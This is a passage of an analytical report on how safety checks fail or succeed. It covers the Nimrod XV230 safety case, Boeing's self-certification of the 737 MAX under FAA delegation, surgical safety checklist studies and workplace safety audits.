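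Haddon-Cave's own chapter supports the critics on the dates. The inspectors' report of July 1998 drew on visits over the previous two years, so the shortages they found must have started before the Strategic Defence Review could have had any effect. It is harder to tell whether the airworthiness system was already failing or merely short of money. The critics also say in Baber's defence that he should have inherited a continuously updated safety case. He found none and commissioned one, which was more than his predecessors had done.

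An earlier decline would spread the blame more widely and make naming ten individuals look less fair, but it would change little about the safety case itself. Even a well-funded team would have missed H73 without reading the reports, and reading them would have taken very few resources.

### Why safety cases turn into paperwork

Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. These faults partly explain why the documents were so poor even though the idea behind them was good.

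Several of the faults in safety cases come from assuming from the start that the aircraft is safe, as happened with the Nimrod. People wrote safety cases because the regulations required them, and followed the same format mechanically each time. They described old aircraft as originally designed, leaving out later wear and repairs.

Other faults arose from who wrote the safety cases. The ministry's teams routinely hired consultants, some of whom had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about, and left out the people who flew and maintained it. Consultants have reason to write at length because a heavy document helps justify an invoice, which Haddon-Cave refers to as the "thud factor". The documents were often obscure, cost far more than the risks warranted, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Even someone who meant to read such a document could easily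 miss H73.

Finally, little happened afterwards that would have exposed these faults. Auditors checked that the authors had followed the process, but not whether their argument was any good. The documents then sat on shelves or in databases that front-line staff could not easily use.

This list is Haddon-Cave's judgement, but anybody planning the Nimrod safety case could have read most of his criticisms in advance, because people had already made similar ones about the railways. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, had recommended safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. In 2001, the year BAE started on the Nimrod safety case, he reported on a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London and warned that railway safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective".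 Railway executives said they had been surprised by how much their employees contributed when asked. Cullen also found that companies wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, and that audits had the weakness Major Holden had described.

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, asked in a 2008 article whether safety cases were working. Haddon-Cave recommends the article to anybody who writes them, and summarises its seven traps:

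- An apologetic safety case explains away an awkward fact about a system because a redesign would be too expensive.
- Under the document-centred view, people aim to produce a document when they should be producing a convincing argument. Kelly thought this the biggest trap.
- An approximation to the truth leaves out the rough edges. It might claim that engineers have acceptably dealt with every hazard and refer the reader to a hazard log, where the position is less tidy.
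- A prescriptive safety case piles up routine detail that looks convincing but doesn't amount to an argument.
- Shelf-ware is a safety case so unapproachable that people are happy never to open it again.
- An imbalance of skills arises when an organisation has somebody to write the safety case but nobody able to challenge it.
- The illusion of pictures is the overconfidence that people get from large, colourful diagrams.

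The Nimrod safety case fell into several of these traps. The account given at the 2004 handover was at best roughly true, and the two organisations that should have challenged it signed without doing so.

The last trap refers partly to Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. The main claim, such as "this pump is safe for routine use", goes at the top, and supporting claims and evidence branch below it. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long. He worried that an author who has written "safe" at the top will look for whatever completes the diagram.

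Richard Hawkins, also at York, thinks the problem is how people use the notation, not the notation itself. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he suggests that authors treat each claim as a proposal and, after adding a layer to the argument, look for reasons to doubt it before going on. These can be rebuttals, which are evidence that a claim is false, or undercutting challenges, which are reasons to think the evidence does not support the claim.

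Both kinds were available for H73. Suppose the claim was that the hot duct was very unlikely to cause a fire, and the evidence was 30 years of safe flying. The rupture on XV227 was at least a partial rebuttal, because it showed that the duct could fail. The refuelling equipment undercut the claim, because the aircraft had flown without it for much of those 30 years. A project team that had to write down objections to its own claims would have had some trouble leaving these out. But a team that does not read its contractor's reports could presumably list objections without much thought too.

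### Risk Cases and an independent regulator

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had similarly said that the argument should be "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe. Each type of aircraft would have one concise Risk Case, maintained throughout the aircraft's life and backed by a single register of risks. Risk Cases would follow six principles, with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" meant that the ministry would stop outsourcing the work to industry and give front-line crews and engineers a major role.

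He also wanted an independent airworthiness authority for military aviation, because during the years of cuts the officers responsible for safety had also been responsible for savings. An independent authority could insist on an expensive repair without missing its own budget target.

These proposals partly conflict. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the Risk Cases and help draw them up. But a regulator that helps write the argument is badly placed to judge it, and might grow attached to its own conclusions as BAE did. Britain's nuclear regulator leaves the case to the operator, so it can review the case sceptically, though this only helps if it actually reads it.

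Nancy Leveson, an engineer and prominent critic of safety cases, drew a harsher conclusion from the crash. She uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave came close to agreeing when he said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by giving people a false sense of security. But he wanted to keep them, and in 2017 he called them "invaluable tools in modern risk management", provided that people use them to think.

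The Nimrod accident fits either view. The safety case gave false reassurance, but without it the duct would still have been there and H73 might never have been listed as a hazard. The method identified the right hazard early, which is a modest point in its favour.

### Has the new system stayed honest?

The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority. By 2013 he was saying that the authority was well on the way to becoming a world-class organisation. But he had designed much of the new system, and three or four years is too short for decay to show.

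The best early evidence that something had changed comes from the Nimrod's replacement, the MRA4. In September 2010, officials from the ministry's equipment organisation were checking BAE's safety case for the aircraft when they found a hot-air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line, much as on XV230. This account comes from a press report reposted in an aviation forum thread, *Nimrod MRA.4*, so it deserves some caution. If the report is accurate, it is encouraging that the officials checked the aircraft itself and not just the document, but alarming that BAE had produced a similar defect four years after the crash.

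Other changes have been slower. The new name has not caught on everywhere, and Ministry of Defence guidance still uses "Safety Case". The first purpose the guidance gives for a safety case is to document evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and that all identified risks are tolerable. A writer who took that literally would start by assuming the system was safe, as the Nimrod safety case did. Hawkins thought in 2025 that practice across industry remained mixed, with many more examples of ineffective safety cases than of good ones.

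The ministry is more positive. On the twentieth anniversary of the crash, its armaments organisation, the NAD Group, said in *Remembering Nimrod XV230* that independent scrutiny and professional challenge had become part of its daily work. Its director of engineering also acknowledged "significant resource challenges" but said they must not become a distraction. The inspectors described the same conflict in 1998, although a senior official now admits to it in public.

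Later accidents do not settle the question. In November 2021 an F-35B fighter crashed on take-off from the carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth after somebody left a protective cover in its air intake. Aerossurance's *The Loss of RAF F-35B ZM152* (2023) argues that asking who left the cover there misses the organisational reasons for the accident. In May 2024 a Spitfire crashed near RAF Coningsby, killing its pilot. UK Aviation News' *Service Inquiry finds decades-old debris likely caused fatal Spitfire crash* (2026) reports that the likely cause was debris that had been in the aircraft for decades. Like the Nimrod's duct, this was an old hazard that years of safe flying had not revealed. But debris in one aircraft is much harder to find than a design flaw that is shared by a whole fleet and already recorded in its hazard log.

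The RAF's Hawk T2 trainers may be a better sign. Years of engine problems have repeatedly restricted how much they can fly, according to Forces News' *How often do Hawks crash?*. The RAF kept flying the Nimrod through decades of fuel leaks, so restrictions on an aircraft with a known fault look like progress, though they may result as much from a shortage of working engines as from caution. To judge the authority, an outsider would need to know which aircraft it had grounded and which safety cases it had sent back. Its accident record is not enough, because the old system also went 30 years without a fire like the one on XV230.

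## How did Boeing come to certify its own aircraft, and what went wrong?

BAE Systems assessed the Nimrod's hazards and its customer signed off the work, but Boeing's own employees signed off much of the work on the 737 MAX, on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later, another MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, new flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

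### Why the FAA delegates its work

An American airliner needs three kinds of approval from the FAA. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly. The two MAX crashes resulted from a fault in the design, while a mistake in the factory caused a panel to blow out of another MAX in 2024.

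Congress has let the FAA delegate some certification work since 1958, and Boeing employees were already making findings for the government on the 707, the company's first jet airliner. After the crashes, the transportation secretary appointed five aviation experts to review the process. Their *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) counted about 7,500 private-sector designees, against some 1,340 staff in the FAA's own certification service. The committee argued that the FAA could not keep up with new technology by itself, partly because engineers who leave industry for a regulator gradually lose touch. Delegation can also, in principle, free the FAA's engineers to concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous while company engineers handle the routine findings. Regulators in Europe and Canada delegate too, and governments now face a similar choice with AI developers, who know their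 own models best.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, each of whom dealt regularly with an adviser at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorises a whole company, which picks and manages a unit of its own employees to act for the government. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives during the MAX programme, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing paid their salaries and benefits, and its managers supervised them.

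ODA also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This spared the specialists a lot of enquiries, but it left a representative with a vague worry no easy way to mention it to anyone at the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators that examined the MAX in 2019, thought this made it harder to communicate concerns freely.

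The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. There were about 60 representatives for each engineer, and the office also covered Boeing's other airliners. The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The special committee considered this typical of a large project, because the FAA grows more comfortable with a design as it learns more about it. But the FAA learned about the MAX largely from Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had made an important change that some of the responsible FAA officials did not know about.

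### One sensor and ten seconds

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a slightly different position, and they made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became dangerously steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

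Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a checklist, and to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches. This worked once, on the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault and a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches. The next crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had removed mention of MCAS from its flight manual, so neither crew would have read about it there.

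Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would react quickly enough. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. One test of one pilot cannot establish an average response time, but a test pilot should, if anything, be quicker than an airline crew facing several alarms at once. Boeing thought the result important enough to include in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew about it. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

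Boeing also had reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of earlier 737s train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on Southwest's orders alone. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan. Boeing never classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn more scrutiny from the FAA.

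In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off. Boeing kept the single sensor anyway. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Boeing did not analyse what would happen if the more powerful version failed.

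In June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot during a test flight. A representative raised the problem of false sensor readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. This is roughly what happened to the Lion Air crew two years later. None of these concerns reached the FAA.

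As with the Nimrod's hazard H73, somebody had identified the danger in writing years before anyone died. The Nimrod's project team had the relevant reports but failed to read them carefully, whereas the FAA did not have Boeing's emails. Boeing's own chief project engineer, Michael Teal, who approved the 2016 redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the slow test pilot. He had relied on his engineers, though he did not supervise any of them.

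### Two official verdicts

The House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and attributed the FAA's failure to regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, so it makes sense to trust the documents it cites more than its characterizations. The staff received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen formal interviews. Most of the damaging details about MCAS come from Boeing's own emails and presentations.

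The committee also reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. The disputes included one over the rudder cables on the MAX and another over lightning protection on the 787, a larger Boeing airliner. The experts considered the designs potentially unsafe and in breach of the rules. More information from Boeing would not have helped, because the experts had already found what they thought was a danger and, like the inspector at the Welsh abattoir, had no power to stop it. The managers may still have been right about the engineering, since experts can be too cautious.

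Surveys suggest that these disputes were part of a wider problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. Neither survey measured how often pressure changed a decision, and the FAA's came after the crashes, when morale was presumably low. Boeing's results are harder to discount, because the company conducted its survey before the crashes, at the height of the MAX's certification.

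The special committee was much less critical. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, and that delegation was "an appropriate and effective tool". It warned that dismantling the system could make flying less safe. Boeing had certified the MAX by amending the 737's original type certificate from 1967, and all the experts the committee asked said that applying for a new certificate would not have made the plane safer.

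This verdict deserves some weight, but less than it seems to. The committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and it did not evaluate the aircraft or its software. Its main evidence that the system works was the safety record of American airlines, whose fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The 346 people killed on the MAX were flying with foreign airlines, so that figure excludes them. The committee also called MCAS "an extension of Boeing's speed trim system", almost exactly how Boeing's staff had decided to describe it in 2013. The description may be technically defensible, but its reuse resembles what Vaughan saw at NASA, where the engineers' early judgement shaped every later review.

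The special committee found that the FAA took part in certifying MCAS, contrary to the common account that Boeing did it alone. The FAA kept the flight controls under its own review for several years before delegating them, and its own pilots tested MCAS in flight. Even if the FAA had delegated nothing, its engineers would have had to learn about the single sensor and the 10-second test from Boeing. The international review team thought the engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details. Delegation was supposed to give the FAA this knowledge through people inside Boeing who worked on the agency's behalf. Those people learned the details but raised them only with their colleagues at Boeing.

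The two committees recommended more similar remedies than their tone suggests. The special committee also wanted the FAA to address undue pressure on representatives and to clarify when representatives could speak directly to FAA specialists.

### Was the MAX compliant but unsafe?

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House committee, chaired by Peter DeFazio, argued that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the regulations themselves were at fault.

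According to the special committee, the rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for a mechanical failure combined with a human one, such as a false sensor reading and a slow pilot. Boeing and the FAA flew the aircraft with MCAS working and with it inoperative. In the crashes, MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it to, but with false data. Boeing had considered false activation in its written analysis, but rated it less hazardous than a runaway stabiliser because it expected pilots to follow the checklist. People could therefore complete every required step and still miss the danger, an example of the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described.

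It is less clear that the aircraft was compliant. The FAA had accepted Boeing's demonstration of compliance, but this did not prove that the aircraft complied, because Boeing had strengthened MCAS without repeating its failure analysis. The special committee found that the process had been followed, but it did not check the engineering.

The aircraft definitely did not comply in one respect. Its approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display, which most airlines did not buy. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, and an authorised representative consented to the delay. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The acting head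 of the FAA told the House committee that safety rules did not require such an alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft.

The committee was therefore right that the rules were inadequate, but that does not excuse everything Boeing did. Better rules could have required a more realistic test of MCAS, but would not have helped with the disagreement alert, because Boeing knowingly broke an existing requirement and the representative went along with it.

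### The new law and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, the act required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and it prohibited interference with representatives. It also created an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its ODA unit. The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* lists the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

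The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit, leaving fewer opportunities to interfere with the representatives. It also found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough ranking, which affects who loses work first in a downturn. The opportunity to retaliate is easier to establish than retaliation itself, but it may be enough to keep people quiet. Some representatives doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them.

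Boeing's written safety procedures matched the international and FAA frameworks, so an auditor who compared the two would have passed the procedures. But many employees found the procedures confusing because they were complicated and kept changing.

In January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The NTSB found that mechanics at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the plug for repairs and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the NTSB also found gaps in Boeing's quality checks and ineffective FAA oversight of how Boeing removed and reinstalled parts.

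A year before the door plug blowout, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) asked the FAA for a special audit of Boeing's production, but the FAA did not do one. She asked again after the blowout, and the FAA began an audit the next day, she recalled at a U.S. Senate hearing. The six-week audit found "multiple instances" in which Boeing and a major supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had failed to meet quality-control requirements, the Oman Observer reported. The FAA did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether an audit in 2023 would have caught the problem with the door plug.

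The FAA's ordinary audits were not well suited to overseeing Boeing's production. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT Office of Inspector General, October 2024) called the agency's oversight "not effective". FAA policy required 18 audits a year for Boeing and all its suppliers combined (Anchorage Daily News, *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog*, 2024). The agency did not use data to decide where to send its auditors. It also did not require its inspectors to review first article inspections, in which a manufacturer checks that a process can produce a part correctly (AIN, *DOT IG*, 2024). Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that employees in some parts of Boeing's production were allowed to inspect their own work.

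The FAA had heard similar criticism before. In 2015 the same inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of ODA companies often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its staff objected to a plan to replace some early engineering reviews with later audits. They thought audits done months or years afterwards were unlikely to find an unsafe design, and that the aircraft would already be carrying passengers by then.

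### Certificates in alternate weeks

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAXs after the crashes, and for new 787s in 2022 because of production faults. Starting in September 2025, Boeing's representatives and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternating weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" from both groups. Boeing regained full authority over these certificates on July 20.

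Alternating the weeks was a sensible way to compare the two groups. Both inspected the same types of aircraft from the same factories, so a bad batch of parts or a new shift of mechanics would usually have affected both. If Boeing's representatives had been much more lenient than the government's inspectors, they should have reported fewer faults. The comparable findings are therefore some evidence against that kind of leniency, which had been a serious worry. The evidence would be stronger if the FAA had given the number of faults each group found, or explained how close the findings had to be to count as comparable.

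The comparison cannot show how many faults both sides missed. Suppose every finished aircraft has ten faults, six in plain view and four behind panels. If Boeing's representatives and the FAA's inspectors each find only the six visible faults during their own weeks, their results will match even though every aircraft leaves with the other four.

The FAA had issued every airworthiness certificate for the MAX since 2019, so its inspectors must have approved the Alaska Airlines aircraft with the bolts missing from its door plug. The trial was therefore comparing Boeing with FAA inspectors who had already missed this kind of fault.

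Rare faults would be hard to detect in any case. At about 40 MAXs a month, each side would inspect roughly 160 aircraft in eight months. If one in 200 had a fault as dangerous as the door plug, each would expect to find fewer than one, even with perfect inspections. Boeing's representatives also knew which weeks were theirs and what the company stood to gain, so they may have been more careful than they will be in five years, when nobody is making the comparison. The FAA could have learned more by having both groups inspect some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's results, or by planting known faults.

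The trial also provides no evidence about how well designs are approved. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design, and the flaw in MCAS was part of that design. Inspectors could have checked every MAX perfectly in 2018 and still passed the Lion Air aircraft, whose MCAS software relied on a single sensor. The FAA had separately renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years in May 2025.

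The decision may still have been reasonable. The final inspection takes place when much of the aircraft is already closed up, and it may not catch many serious faults whoever performs it. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that giving up this inspection would let inspectors spend more time on risks earlier in production. An inspector watching mechanics refit a door plug is much more likely to notice a missing bolt than one who sees the finished cabin. But this argument depends on the inspectors moving to the earlier stages.

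Boeing's incentives are no easier to manage than before. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA has gradually raised its monthly limit on MAX production from 38 to 47. Boeing has struggled to build more than 42 a month, and is preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs from its commercial workforce, partly through layoffs. If any of those jobs belong to representatives, the cuts will test whether the expert panel was right to worry about furlough ranking. The financial penalties are small. Ryan (2026) reports in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* a fine for 737 production and safety violations that amounts to about an hour and a half of the company's 2018 gross profit.

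On November 20, 2026, the inspector general announced a new audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, citing the door-plug blowout and several critical reports. The auditors will examine how the FAA checks the systems manufacturers use to monitor suppliers in the US and abroad, which the office last audited in 2008. They will also examine the FAA's recently revised method of assessing risk, according to the German article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. The auditors have no findings yet. A useful first step could be to ask how the inspectors who used to issue Boeing's certificates now spend their time.

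## Do checklists and audits reduce harm when someone measures?

Airliners crash too rarely for the FAA's trial at Boeing to have shown whether either group of inspectors prevented accidents. Surgery is easier to study because roughly one patient in a hundred dies after a major operation, hospitals record the deaths, and surgeons in a single Canadian province can perform more than 100,000 operations in three months. Some of the best evidence on whether safety checks reduce harm therefore comes from studies of a one-page checklist that surgical teams are supposed to read aloud.

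### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, introduce themselves by name, and later count the sponges and needles.

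Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists*, an article on the human side of using the list, reports these as reductions of 47% and 36%. It also cites a study of emergency surgery in which deaths fell by 62%, but that study drew on the same eight hospitals, so it adds little independent support.

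Deaths nearly halved, from about 56 patients in the first period to 32 in the second, which is a very large effect for a checklist. But no hospital went without the checklist for comparison, so the drop would include the effect of anything else that improved in those months. The staff also knew that researchers were watching.

The researchers also tracked six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams completed all six for about 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so more than 40% of patients still missed at least one step even after deaths had fallen by half. The checklist may have helped in ways nobody measured, for instance by making it easier for a nurse to speak up. But it is odd that deaths fell so much when practice changed only modestly. Some later papers also overstate the strength of the study's design. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist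 decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, for example, wrongly calls it randomised.

### Ontario makes it compulsory

In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

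The study was easily large enough to detect an effect like the one Haynes and colleagues found, which would have meant about 350 fewer deaths in three months, but it was too small to settle whether the checklist had a modest effect. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the true death rate did fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, a study would need around 300,000 operations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A fall of that size would save one life for every 1,700 operations or so, which would be well worth a few minutes of talking per operation.

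Smaller studies are much less likely to show whether checklists work. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopaedic operations in which complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%. The fall was not significant, and the study was too small to distinguish a useful checklist from a useless one. An American study in the same review covered 6,935 operations and found practically no change in deaths or in wound infections overall. Infections fell from 24.1% to 11.5% after colorectal surgery and rose from 7.4% to 13.9% after cardiac surgery, though the rise could easily have been chance. With seven specialties, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change even if the checklist does nothing.

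### Did anyone read the list aloud?

The other popular explanation for the Ontario result is that the teams filled in the form without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that this was the likely reason.

*Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy et al., 2012) had already shown that staff can record a checklist as complete without doing most of the checks. At an American children's hospital, records showed that teams had completed the part of the checklist before the first cut in 100% of operations. The researchers' observers watched 142 of these operations and found that no team completed every item and that teams completed 4 of the 13 on average. The crew of the Bedford jet also had a checklist and skipped the control check before 98% of takeoffs, but the hospital also had records showing that the checks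 had been done.

The observers watched only one hospital in Texas, so their findings can't show whether Ontario's surgeons were as careless. If supporters attribute every good result to the checklist and every bad one to teams not really using it, no study can count as evidence against the checklist. To test whether poor use explains the bad results, researchers would have to measure whether teams did the checks and whether patients did better where they had.

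There is a little evidence from measured outcomes that checklists reduce harm. *Effect of an Office-Based Surgical Safety System on Patient Outcomes* describes a study of surgery in doctors' offices, where teams completed an average of 87% of the items on each checklist. Complications fell from 15.1 to 2.72 per 100 patients. The share of operations in which staff marked the correct site and side rose from 69.9% to 97.8%, so at least one item changed what people did. But the study had only about 200 patients in each period and no comparison group. Nobody died in either period, and the falls in infections and emergency calls amounted to a couple of patients each. Something besides the checklist probably contributed to the 82% reduction in complications, because the drop is so large.

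### Was the first result too good?

A third possibility is that the checklist works, but much less well than the eight-hospital study suggested. It may help most where care is worst. In that study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four poorer hospitals and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four richer ones, where the drop could have been chance. Ontario's death rate was 0.71% before the checklist, so it had less room to fall.

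*World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact* suggests much the same explanation for Ontario. It reports a before-and-after study at a 500-bed teaching hospital in Chile, where the odds of dying were almost 30% lower once the checklist was in use. The hospital already had high standards for Chile, so the explanation requires only that care had room for improvement, not that it was terrible.

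In most later studies, deaths fell by much less than 47%. At an Australian hospital that introduced the checklist halfway through a five-year period, deaths fell by 23.3%. An Italian study found 27% fewer deaths within 90 days of surgery but no difference within 30 days. This is strange, because one would expect a check made in the operating theatre to matter most in the first few weeks.

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, summarises a study of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014, covering more than five million patients. The checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Before hospitals introduced it, the surgical death rate was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year. The rate then fell by 0.069 points a year during the introduction and 0.019 afterwards. Patients who did not have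 surgery saw no such improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the results. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and its effect cannot be separated in this study from that of any other changes the programme made to surgery.

Random assignment deals with some of these problems. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a trial in two Norwegian hospitals in which five surgical specialties started using the checklist in random order. At most stages some specialties had it and others did not, so the researchers could account for general trends. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. The trial randomised only five specialties, and staff knew whether they were using the checklist,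 but it is better evidence than another before-and-after study would be.

The studies make it likely that the checklist prevents complications when teams actually use it. It probably prevents some deaths too, though far fewer than half in a hospital that already does well. Ontario's results are the best guide to what a government can expect in the first few months after it orders every hospital to adopt a checklist and has the hospitals report their own compliance.

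### What safety auditors find

There is much less evidence on audits. Researchers have rarely measured whether workplace injuries fall after a safety audit. Most studies instead describe what the auditors examined and what they asked people to change.

In *Audit masquerade*, safety practitioner Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae examined 327 corrective actions, the changes that auditors tell an organisation to make, from audits at one large organisation. An episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, which discussed the paper with Hutchinson, describes the connection between the audits and physical improvements in safety as weak. In an interview with Kell, *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety* (2025), Hutchinson said the organisation's auditors were very good at checking whether a plan existed and had been signed recently, but almost never looked at the thing that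 could hurt people. If the danger was a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, they read the vehicle management plan, and if it was a fall, they read the permit for working at height.

*Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* reports a similar pattern from a field test on two construction projects. The client audited 12 activities using checklists about the precautions that prevent fatal accidents. Of 144 items checked, 44 were unsatisfactory. Forty of those involved inadequate documentation, and only four concerned physical conditions that an auditor could see.

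The client summarised the results in a "barrier index", the share of items in order, which came to 69%. Counting only visible physical faults would have raised it to 97%. Neither figure measures how safe the sites were. The auditors used documents where observation and interviews could not settle whether a precaution was adequate, but a missing inspection certificate for a crane may mean that nobody has inspected the crane or only that the certificate is kept elsewhere. Someone who sees only the 69% cannot tell whether the sites need physical repairs or better record-keeping.

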